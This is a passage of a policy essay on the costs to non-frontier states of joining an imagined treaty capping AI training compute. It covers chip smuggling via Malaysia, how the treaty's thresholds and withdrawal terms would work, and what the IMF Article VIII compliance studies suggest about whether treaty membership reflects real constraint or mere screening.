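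Belfield's plan for domestic regulation is lighter. Companies would report large data centres, and auditors would later receive anonymised records of how much the chips were used. Miotti et al. and Aguirre propose hardware licences that would start at larger clusters than Scher et al.'s register. Finke's example specifies no register.

For a country such as Malaysia, turning customers away would cost more than registering chips. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Data centres made up 43.9% of investment approved in Malaysia in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. If China stayed out of a treaty that required members to refuse outsiders, Malaysia could lose up to half of its data-centre business. If China joined,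 Malaysia would have to refuse only the runs that broke the cap.

Such losses can happen quickly. In November 2026, investors expected new American controls after allegations that a regional cloud company had diverted chips to China. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months. A scandal and uncertainty about American policy caused this, so a treaty with clear rules and a long lead time might do less damage.

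The controls came within days. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need an American licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, except to qualifying American-owned buyers. The remote-access licence requirement described earlier applies worldwide, and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

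A treaty duty to refuse large Chinese customers would thus add less to Malaysia's costs now than it would have in October. It would still be a more lasting constraint than US rules, because the United States can drop its rules when it likes, while Malaysia could not drop a treaty duty as easily. The United States issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and has now formally rescinded most of it.

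The Gulf states would probably lose fewer Chinese customers, because their largest projects serve American companies. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so the site could hold about 700,000 of them and finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks. If the treaty made members responsible for data centres in their territory, the United Arab Emirates would have to forbid such runs once the site was operating, though it could still host models for users. If the United States had not joined, OpenAI could do that training there instead.

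### Policing a transit route

Malaysia may also be a route by which smuggled chips reach China. Juniewicz's report for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares the two countries' trade records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but does not prove smuggling. Customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination, so a server that a Malaysian factory sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's exports to China.

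If smuggling does explain the gap, stopping it is a demanding duty. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers, falsely declared as electric components and worth about $12.2 million, in the free-trade zone of the country's main airport, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At that price, roughly $400,000 each, the gap in the trade figures comes to about 8,000 servers, or eleven a day for two years. The October seizure and another in June caught 102 servers in total.

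Owners can also be hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found opaque corporate ownership among the firms involved. Its findings rest on six months of government records, and it thinks they almost certainly understate how many chips smugglers divert.

Malaysia already does part of what a treaty might require. In March 2025 its trade minister said the United States wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or ship them through the country. But according to Teoh, Malaysia does not license imports of AI chips or require data centres to disclose their end users. Scher and colleagues' transfer rule would cover imports and apply to Chinese chips as well as American ones. The imagined treaty has no rules on shipments, so it would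 not require Malaysia to change its customs service.

### Administration, dues and sanctions

All members would have some administrative work. A state with no large clusters might need only a short law, a small office and an almost empty register. Scher and colleagues' draft would become intrusive once anybody there planned a training run above 10^22 FLOP, which costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and give written approval, and the treaty's technical body could examine all the training code and data. Hosting the inspectors could cost a university in Brazil more than the run.

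Dues matter much less. In Scher and colleagues' draft, only Executive Council members pay for the regular budget. Even if every member contributed, the poorest would pay only $5,000 a year to an agency that cost $500 million annually, if it used the United Nations' minimum rate of 0.001% of the budget.

Sanctions could be far more expensive. Scher and colleagues would have each member assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in states outside the treaty. A small state could meet that duty by not interfering. But if a treaty required all members to sanction the United States or China, the lost trade could exceed all the other costs combined. Neither the imagined treaty nor Finke's example includes such a requirement, though Finke accepts that violations might lead to sanctions.

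A treaty without compulsory sanctions would currently place almost no burden on most states. The burden would be larger for chip-making states under a draft that regulates supply, and for the main data-centre hosts under almost any draft that holds them responsible for what happens on their territory.

### The same capability with less compute

Future costs are harder to estimate, partly because developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of about six each year. If that continued for three years, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP (10^26 / 6^3).

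The cost would fall from about $100 million to about $500,000 at the price per operation used earlier. A cluster of 100 H100s would need almost 80 years for the $100 million run and four and a half months for the $500,000 run. Most of the 16 to 21 states with models above 10^23 FLOP could probably manage the smaller run.

The result depends heavily on the rate. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that existing estimates in 2025 ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

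| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

Even at the fastest rate, states would not all gain the capability on schedule. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and a method that saves compute on a very large model may save less on a small one. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A state could therefore, with little warning, become able to build a restricted model.

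### Fixed, rising and falling thresholds

What this means for a member depends on how the treaty adjusts its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP when the state joins.

| Threshold | Level after three years | Non-frontier states it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 FLOP | Those where somebody would spend around $50 million on a run |
| Rises with the largest runs | About 10^28 FLOP | Those that catch up with the leaders |
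| Falls as efficiency improves | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | Probably most of the 16 to 21 states above, and others |

Under a fixed threshold, better algorithms let a member's developers legally build models that only the frontier companies can build today, without bringing the member any closer to the limit. The threshold starts to bind when somebody in the state would otherwise train above it, which becomes more likely as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI expects each dollar of hardware to buy about 1.3 times as much computing power every year, which would cut the cost of a 10^26 run from $100 million to about $45 million in three years.

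Epoch AI's median projection is 80 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. The first models above 10^27 FLOP would appear about a year later than those above 10^26, but there would still be more than 100 by 2030. The first model above 10^28 FLOP would appear in 2028 in the median projection, and a year earlier or later in the other two scenarios.

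Belfield thinks a frontier run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, which is 2,000 times a cap fixed at 10^26. The largest known run in mid-2025 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. One two-thousandth of that is 2.3 × 10^23, a little above the level developers in 16 to 21 states had reached. If frontier compute grew as fast as Belfield thinks possible and smaller developers kept pace, the cap might bind a dozen or more states by 2030, compared with one in mid-2025.

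So far the projections look too high. The median projection was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's data showed only two in mid-2025, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below that level. Other companies may have trained many models above it, but 30 is hard to reach if a leading developer mostly stays below it. The conservative scenario, with about 10 models by 2027, now looks at least as plausible as the median. However, it assumed disappointing progress and a plateau in investment, and progress in 2026 was strong.

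Epoch AI's projections count a model and its post-trained versions as one model, so a regulator might count more. A treaty that treated each version separately would cover more models, but most of the additional ones would come from the same companies and states.

A rising threshold would keep the future burden on most members light. Belfield describes 10^26 FLOP as a standard that should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. If it rose as fast as Epoch AI expects the largest runs to grow, 4.6-fold a year, it would be close to 10^28 after three years. This approach suits a licensing duty but not a ban, because a ban that rose as fast as the frontier would stop nobody. Finke instead suggests raising a cap in steps, each after developers and governments have met an agreed condition, such as progress in safety research.

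A falling threshold would burden non-frontier states the most. To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, a cap would have to drop as fast as efficiency improved, and the limit on unmonitored chips would have to drop with it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft would shrink to 0.07 in three years. A high-end gaming card has about a third of an H100's capacity, so nearly every state would have owners to police. Scher and colleagues do not want to monitor consumer computers, which is one reason they would restrict research into better algorithms.

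Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Most treaty members would have no say, because only council members could vote on the approval.

### Expected cost and the right to leave

A simple formula combines present and future costs:

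expected cost of joining = C + p × L

C is the present cost, p is the probability that the state will reach the limit while still a member, and L is what it would lose then, compared with having stayed out.

Suppose, hypothetically, that membership costs a state $20 million over ten years and has a 5% chance of blocking a domestic project worth $4 billion. The expected future cost is then $200 million, ten times the present cost. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected future cost would be only $4 million. A treaty that costs almost nothing today can therefore be expensive for a state with modest prospects in AI, though not for one with none.

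L also depends on how members treat outsiders. If members would deny chips to any state that stayed out, its project might have failed anyway, and the state would lose little by joining.

The right to leave reduces the future part of the expected cost. A state that sees a conflict coming can give notice and leave before reaching the limit, which lowers p. If the conflict comes as a surprise, the state loses only the cost of delay until the notice period ends, plus any damage from leaving. Suppose each month of delay costs the $4 billion project $50 million. With a four-month notice period, L falls to $200 million, and the future part of the expected cost falls from $200 million to $10 million, as long as nobody punishes the state for leaving.

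Finke recommends a notice period of four months. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long. If a state outside the agreement got enough chips for a training run at the limit and began to build a data centre, members who gave notice at that point could resume training before the outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years.

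If the treaty only set a cap, even this much notice might do little to hinder a departing state, which could build its data centre during the four months and start training on the day it left. Scher and colleagues' hardware rules would make that harder. Each transfer of AI chips would need approval, and the Executive Council would weigh the risk of withdrawal before letting a state buy chip-making machines.

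Finke would let members withdraw only if they could point to extraordinary events. A member would have a weak case if its reason was that one of its companies now wanted to train a larger model. Other governments might refuse to recognise the withdrawal, as many did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke also proposes that the agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension, which limits how long a member is exposed to the risk.

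If no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty without such a clause unless all the parties consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The future burden of membership would therefore return to nearly its full size in law, though a government could still break the treaty. Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A small state that imports all its chips has more to fear from breaking the treaty, so the same exit terms may bind it more tightly than a large one.

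### Pooled frontier projects

Non-frontier states that are trying to build frontier models together are the most likely to reach a limit. The European Union has taken steps towards this. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, for training very large models. If these chips were only as fast as H100s, one site would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A cap at that level would bind the host state as soon as somebody wanted to use the whole site for a longer training run.

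Judged on hardware alone, such a project would probably not catch up. Even in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, the largest training cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion, and the European fund is smaller than that and spread over several sites. But if Anthropic could advance the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, one gigafactory has enough compute to train a model near today's frontier. Hiring people who know how to train it would be harder than getting the compute. Success is still doubtful, but more likely than the budgets suggest.

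How much these states would lose under a cap depends on whether the United States and China accept it too. If both stay out, as in the imagined treaty, the Europeans would hold back their own project while the leaders moved further ahead, and L would be close to the project's full value. If both join, the leaders stop at the same cap, and a European developer with comparable methods could match them by spending about $100 million on a training run. Europe would give up a small chance of overtaking the leaders and get a much better chance of matching them.

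Middle powers could also take part in other states' projects. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs together. If a treaty capped those runs, a partner such as Canada might lose its share of the benefits even if it hosted no frontier developer. A treaty might instead allow one international project to exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their proposed restrictions, and Finke assumes that the limits would still apply to everyone else. A middle power with a share in that project might then gain more from membership than it gave up.

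## What a state's decision to join shows about a treaty

Most of the imagined treaty's 191 members would give up little by joining and would keep to the cap without effort. With 191 members and no violations, the treaty might appear to be working. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about when wide membership and compliance show that a treaty works, using evidence from arms control, trade, pollution and international finance.

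### High compliance with undemanding treaties

In the early 1990s several scholars, among them Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and Oran Young, reported that states generally comply with their treaties, even though other states rarely punish violations. They attributed most violations to vague wording, governments' lack of means to comply, and economic or social changes beyond anyone's control. They therefore recommended technical help, better dispute procedures and more openness, and saw little use for sanctions.

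In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance with treaties is high but deny that this shows states will keep almost any promise without a threat of punishment. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend much effort negotiating one that they expect members to keep breaking. High compliance could also mean that states promise little more than they would have done anyway, and compliance figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

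They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets have done harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and at fifteen concerts in a district that made no cuts. Both counts are low and about equal, so she decides that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, and she cannot learn much from the mistakes until she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

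For treaties, the counterpart of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from their baselines. They suggest estimating a baseline from the situation at signing or by extending the trend from the years before, and they admit that both methods are crude.

By this standard, several famous treaties were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly their existing numbers, when the United States was not building any more. The 1979 follow-up agreement reduced launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. A cap of 10^27 FLOP on AI training would have been similarly shallow for Anthropic in 2026.

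A treaty can also look deeper than it is because the baseline has moved. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count the START treaty as evidence that states will make large sacrifices without any threat. It cut the warheads it covered by 40% and had no enforcement provisions, but the trend in Soviet arms production came from a political system that no longer existed. Something similar could happen with AI if developers found ways to advance without large training runs. Judged against the old trend, a cap would then seem to have prevented dozens of runs that nobody wanted to do any more.

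Deeper treaties generally need more enforcement, and Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading states to show why. Without a treaty, each state charges a tariff of 100%. Under a treaty, either state would gain in the short run by cheating while the other complied, but the other can punish it by raising its own tariff for some time. In their example, two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because as cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

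The exact numbers depend on the assumed payoffs and on how much governments care about the future, but the general pattern still matters for AI. If members obeyed a cap that none of them had wanted to exceed, their compliance would be weak evidence that they would obey a lower cap.

A treaty can also cause high compliance. From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times as much oil as international rules allowed. The rules then changed to require separate ballast tanks, and nearly all owners installed them. Ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. It is fairly clear that owners would not have installed the tanks without the rules, because the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space.

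### Added constraint

Depth describes what a treaty requires. Its effect depends on how much members actually change, which can be less than the text requires if they cheat. A treaty's added constraint is the total change it causes among its members, measured from each member's baseline.

For the imagined cap, let bᵢ be the number of training runs above the cap that developers in state i would carry out in a year without the treaty, and let aᵢ be the number they carry out with it. Then:

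added constraint = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ)

In the hypothetical case in the table below, American developers would otherwise carry out 20 such runs a year, Chinese developers 5, and everyone else none. A state complies if none of its developers exceeds the cap.

| Outcome | Compliance rate | Runs prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| 191 states join and comply, while the United States and China stay out | 100% | 0 |
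| All 193 join, and the United States and China ignore the cap | 99% | 0 |
| All 193 join, China complies, and the United States ignores the cap | 99.5% | 5 |
| All 193 join, China complies, and American runs fall from 20 to 4 | 99.5% | 21 |
| All 193 join and comply | 100% | 25 |

If both frontier states cheat, 191 of the 193 members still comply, which gives a compliance rate of 99%. The rate can be 100% whether the treaty prevents every run or none. It also measures how many states comply, not the number of violations, so four American violations lower it by the same amount as twenty.

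A treaty with a poor record of compliance can therefore achieve more than one with a perfect record. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the largest navies between the world wars, as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The treaty let navies convert unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States broke that limit with the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which were closer to 36,000 tons, but it also gave up two battle cruisers by converting them.

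The formula does not include the number of members, so a treaty between the United States and China alone would prevent the same 25 runs if both complied. Downs and colleagues suggest that small groups may even achieve more, because they can leave out states that would often need to break strict rules. They note that many deep agreements have few members and that large ones tend to be shallow, but they don't know whether governments have to choose between depth and wide membership.

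The simple sum of a treaty's effects needs some corrections. If a cap makes an American company move a training run to a state outside the treaty, the run leaves the members' total but still takes place, so an observer should subtract it from the treaty's effect. Duties of different kinds, such as a cap on training and a register of chips, need a common measure before anyone can add their effects. The sum can also change from year to year, for instance when a new government would have preferred to drop the rule.

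### Constrained, screened and untouched states

Under a treaty that caps compute at 10^25 FLOP, three different kinds of member state can look identical in a compliance table if all their developers stay below the cap.

| Kind of member | What would happen without the treaty | Added constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | A company would train a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP | One run prevented |
| Screened | A company could do the same, but the government has already decided to forbid it | None |
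| Untouched | Nobody in the state could or would train such a model | None |

A state can be in different rows for different duties. South Korea might be unaffected by a high cap on training but constrained by a rule that lets inspectors into its memory-chip factories. A state can also move between rows when its government changes its position or one of its developers catches up.

Screening does not change what members do, but it can still be useful. If only states willing to comply join, other governments and investors can tell from the membership list whom they can rely on. Von Stein (2005) explains in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that for this to work, joining must take enough political effort beforehand that a government with no intention of complying stays away. A government that does intend to comply will make the same effort because it expects to benefit from membership for years.

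When a state gives up nothing by joining, this sorting doesn't happen. Suppose 40% of non-frontier governments would enforce the cap against a domestic developer if they ever had one, and 60% would not. With no developer to restrain, both kinds of government can sign for the sake of good relations, and each joins with probability 0.95. Willing governments then make up 40% of the members, the same share as among all non-frontier governments.

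Now suppose joining required a state to pass a licensing law and pay for an inspectorate, so that willing governments joined with probability 0.8 and unwilling ones with probability 0.2. Willing governments would then make up 73% of the members (0.32 out of 0.44). The treaty would have fewer members, but each one's decision to join would be better evidence of its intentions.

Few states are completely unaffected by the conditions, because a state that joins may be bound by them later. A government with a 5% chance of later hosting a large AI project has some reason to hesitate, and more reason if it does not intend to keep its word. Its decision to join is therefore weak evidence that it intends to comply, but a state with no prospects in AI provides no such evidence by joining.

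### How joining should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that members will enforce the treaty. Governments took part in the negotiations and have a better idea, so their decisions might reveal what they expect. If E stands for enforcement and J for a particular set of states joining, the observer's new belief should be:

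P(E given J) = P(J given E) × P(E) / [P(J given E) × P(E) + P(J given not E) × P(not E)]

When the starting belief is 50%, this reduces to the first probability of joining divided by the sum of the two. The result depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not on how likely the states are to join overall.

The next table applies the rule to hypothetical figures. Where two states join, it assumes that they decide independently, so their probabilities multiply.

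| Who joins | Probability if they expect enforcement | Probability if they do not | Belief in enforcement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One non-frontier state | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Both frontier states, which want to avoid limits | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 6% |
| Both frontier states, which want mutual restraint | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 80% |

If a non-frontier state is equally likely to join either way, its joining leaves the belief at 50%. The belief stays at 50% even if 191 such states join, because each one multiplies both probabilities by the same number, which doesn't change their ratio.

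The frontier states' decisions to join are evidence about whether the treaty will be enforced, but whether they count for or against enforcement depends on what the states want. If each would rather keep its companies free, it will readily sign a treaty it expects to go unenforced and will usually refuse one it expects to be enforced. An observer who thought enforcement was 50% likely should then lower that to about 6% on learning that both have joined. If each wants to stop and fears only that the other will cheat, enforcement makes the treaty worth joining, and the same news should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 80%.

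An observer will rarely know whether states joined because they want restraint or because they want to avoid limits. Someone who starts out thinking the two motives equally likely, and then sees both states join, should put the probability that they want restraint at about 35%. It falls from 50% because states that want to avoid limits are very likely to sign an empty treaty, while states that want restraint join even an enforced one only some of the time. With other figures, the probability could be above 50%.

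The United States and China would also watch each other closely, so treating their decisions as independent overstates the evidence their joining provides. If they always moved together, their joining would count as one decision, and the table's 6% and 80% would become 20% and 67%.

Even when joining requires a state to give up a lot, interpreting its decision therefore means guessing at its motives. Changed behaviour is more direct evidence. If a company cancels a training run that it had budgeted for, or a regulator refuses a licence and the company obeys, an observer can learn something about the treaty without knowing why the government signed. The observer still needs to know what the company would have done without the treaty. Researchers have tried to answer that kind of question statistically for several treaties, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one of the most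 closely argued debates concerns a rule about foreign currency.

### An optional duty at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. Article VIII of its founding treaty requires a state to let people obtain and transfer currency for ordinary international payments, such as those for imports or interest on a loan. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, chose this duty to test whether law changes what governments do, because IMF members can decide whether to accept it. A new member may keep its existing restrictions indefinitely under transitional arrangements, but once it accepts Article VIII, it cannot withdraw its acceptance.

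Simmons estimates that an IMF member had about a 25% chance of accepting the duty within five years of joining and a 50% chance within 31 years. The IMF rarely punishes members that accept the duty and then break it, but it publishes data on every member's restrictions. Researchers can therefore compare members that accepted the duty with those that did not.

In the simplest comparison, the duty appears to have a large effect. Von Stein counts yearly observations of up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. States that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for states that had not. If the duty caused the whole gap, it would have cut the chance of restrictions by 50 percentage points.

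Governments that accept the duty tend to be ones that already favour open markets, so hardly anyone believes that accepting it explains the whole gap between them and other governments. Simmons, von Stein and Hopkins disputed how much of the gap remains after allowing for this, including in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005).

| Study | Method | Estimated cut in the chance of restrictions |
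|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Regression with controls for measured differences | 18 points one year after the last restriction, 27 points after two years |
| Von Stein | Selection model that also allows for unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year of open payments, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Comparison of matched countries | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 points in the year after |

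### The effect after measured differences

Simmons used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model controlled for economic growth, swings in the prices of exports and imports, the balance of payments, foreign-currency reserves, IMF loans and the time since a country last had restrictions. For otherwise similar countries one year after their last restriction, the estimated probability of restrictions was 0.87 for those without the duty and 0.69 for those with it.

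The effect faded after the second year. Among countries that had gone five years without restrictions, the probability was 5.8% without the duty and 3.5% with it, and by the sixth year there was almost no difference. Simmons argues that governments that have recently lifted restrictions need to convince investors that the change will last, and a legal promise gives them more to lose by going back. Later, the officials who ran the controls have gone and businesses have adapted, so few governments would bring the restrictions back even without a legal promise.

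A high cap on AI training puts most states in the position of those long-open countries from the first day. They have almost no chance of exceeding the cap with or without the treaty, so the treaty has almost nothing to prevent. Even if Simmons's largest estimate is exactly right, it applies to governments with a real temptation to break the rule and is no reason to expect an effect in the rest.

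The same data show how little a membership list can reveal about a particular state. The Dominican Republic had accepted Article VIII before the period began, so a count of states under the duty would have included it every year, but it restricted payments in all 31 years.

Simmons also found that governments follow their neighbours. When the share of states in a region that had accepted the duty rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the others accepted it rose by about 31%. Governments that had accepted it were also more likely to break it when others in the region did. Simmons thinks competition for trade and investment is the most likely reason.

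Many weak signals may not add up to a strong one, since governments that join an AI treaty because their neighbours have joined add very little evidence that members will enforce it. Suppose each non-frontier state would join with a probability of 0.95 if members will enforce the treaty and 0.94 if they won't. If all 191 joined and had decided independently, an observer's belief in enforcement should rise from 50% to 88%. If each of the eight regions in Simmons's data decided as a bloc, that belief should rise only to 52%.

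### Allowing for what nobody can measure

Von Stein objects that some of the reasons for accepting Article VIII do not appear in any data set. A government may be unusually committed to open markets, or unusually keen to be in good standing with the IMF. Either attitude would make it more likely to accept the duty and less likely to restrict payments, so an analyst using an ordinary regression would attribute the effect of that attitude to the duty.

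States' behaviour before signing supports this suspicion. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they accepted the duty. After allowing for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish states in those four years from states that had already signed. This fits the IMF's usual practice of pressing governments to remove their restrictions before encouraging them to accept Article VIII.

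Von Stein's model has two parts, which in simplified form are:

inclination to sign = θ + wγ + μ

inclination to restrict = α + xβ + ε

A state signs if the first quantity is above zero, and it restricts payments if the second is. θ and α are starting levels, w and x are measured conditions such as economic growth, and γ and β are the weights on those conditions. μ and ε represent everything unmeasured. If enthusiasm for open markets raises μ and lowers ε, the two are negatively correlated, and a method that ignores the correlation will overestimate the effect of signing.

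Von Stein estimated the second equation separately for signatories and other states, allowing the unmeasured terms in the two equations to be correlated. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for the others, though the second figure could be due to chance. After adjusting for these correlations, Von Stein found that the duty made a difference of 13 points in a country's first year without restrictions and almost none later. Von Stein concludes that selection accounts for between 31% and 95% of the effect in the ordinary model, depending on the year, and that Article VIII mainly screened states.

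Screening at the IMF worked because a government usually had to remove its restrictions before the IMF would encourage it to sign. A non-frontier state has no large training runs to stop before it joins an AI treaty with a high cap. If von Stein is right, the list of Article VIII states at least identified governments that had opened their economies, but the AI treaty's list of 191 states would identify no comparable group.

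Frontier states could produce the pattern von Stein describes. If American and Chinese developers first agreed to stop at some limit, and their governments then signed a treaty with the same limit, large training runs would end shortly before the treaty began. An analyst who simply compared members with non-members would credit the treaty with a change the companies had already made.

### Screening and constraining together

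Simmons and Hopkins reply that von Stein's title presents a false choice, because a treaty can both screen and constrain. It screens because a government has to win political support at home before it can ratify, and one that does not intend to comply will often decide not to bother. Later, a recession or a change in export prices may tempt even a government that joined sincerely to break its promise. If it holds back because it has staked its reputation on complying, the treaty has also constrained it.

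They also disagree about what good behaviour before signing shows. A government that plans to accept a duty may remove its restrictions early to make sure it can cope without them. The treaty would then have caused the change, and an estimate of the constraint it adds should count that change, because the right comparison is with a world without Article VIII. Von Stein anticipates this argument and gives reasons to doubt it. Signatories restricted more often in later years than in the year they signed, which would be odd if they were trying to protect a reputation. States that eventually signed also restricted less than states that never did, even long before signing.

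The statistical part of the reply is more damaging to von Stein's estimate. The model of why states sign used a marker for the years after signing in order to ignore them. The marker applies only to countries that have signed, so it predicts their status perfectly, and the usual method then has no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins found that the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

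They also show that selection explains only a small part of the difference between the two earlier papers. When they set both correlations in von Stein's model to zero, which removes the correction for unmeasured differences, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the rest came from how the two papers handled the time since a country's last restriction. With von Stein's treatment of time, Simmons's original method gives 12.4 points.

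Even that low figure represents a substantial effect. Simmons and Hopkins calculated that a country one year past its last restriction had a 24% chance of restricting again if it had not accepted the duty and an 11% chance if it had.

For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins looked for pairs of similar countries. They examined six years for each of 66 countries that accepted Article VIII: the four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. They then searched 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign, looking for the same record of restrictions in the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They used a government's policy on foreign investment flows, its membership of the world trade system and its level of democracy as signs of its will to open its economy.

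Between 42 and 47 of the 66 signers had good matches, depending on how gaps in the data were filled. In the year after signing, signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1. For the year of signing, the estimate was 17.7 points, and the interval just included zero.

The matched comparison is easier to believe than either regression because it compares countries that behaved alike until one of them signed. But it leaves out about a third of the signers and assumes that the paired countries did not differ in any important unmeasured way, the assumption von Stein had questioned. The treaty seems likely to have constrained its signers somewhat, but the interval includes both very small and very large effects.

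In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) again matched countries, this time to study governments that had moved to the left or right since their country accepted Article VIII. Screening should explain compliance least in these cases. A shift from right to left weakened the effect of the Article VIII duty but did not remove it. The later government had inherited a promise it might not have made, so its compliance is better evidence of constraint than compliance by the government that signed.

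An AI treaty's effect would therefore be easier to see after a change of government in a frontier state than at signing. If a new president wanted to remove all limits on training but kept a cap inherited from the previous government, the treaty would probably be part of the reason, though domestic law or public opinion could also explain it.

The reply by Simmons and Hopkins also leaves open the possibility that a treaty will later constrain members it does not affect today. A state that gave nothing up to join has still made a legal promise, and it may care about its reputation when its first large developer appears. But because joining required no sacrifice, its government never had to build support for one, and unwilling governments were not screened out. The treaty would have to rely on constraint alone, without the screening that helped at the IMF. Until some of these states reach the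 limit, their membership is not evidence of whether the treaty can constrain them.

### Too few frontier states to compare

Researchers could not repeat the IMF studies for a high cap on AI training. Almost every IMF member has importers and borrowers who need foreign currency, so almost every government could break Article VIII, and many had reason to. Simmons and Hopkins could therefore compare dozens of signers with more than a thousand comparison periods. A cap that binds only the United States and China would give researchers only two cases, and if both joined, there would be no similar state outside the treaty to compare them with.

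Adding the other members to the sample would make the treaty's effect harder to detect. Suppose the treaty made developers in each of the two frontier states 24 percentage points less likely to exceed the cap, about the same as the matched estimate for Article VIII, and had no effect elsewhere. The average effect across all 193 members would be a quarter of a percentage point. The confidence interval in the matched IMF study was about 39 points wide, so a similar study of all 193 members could easily find no effect even if the treaty had worked in both frontier states.

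To measure the treaty's effect, a researcher would have to compare what developers in each frontier state trained under it with records of what they had planned to train. Those records would need to date from before the developers expected a limit. A developer that expected one might rush to finish a large training run, or announce ambitious plans in order to be seen giving them up, and either would make the treaty's effect look larger than it was.

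## Who joined earlier treaties and AI statements that asked little of most signatories

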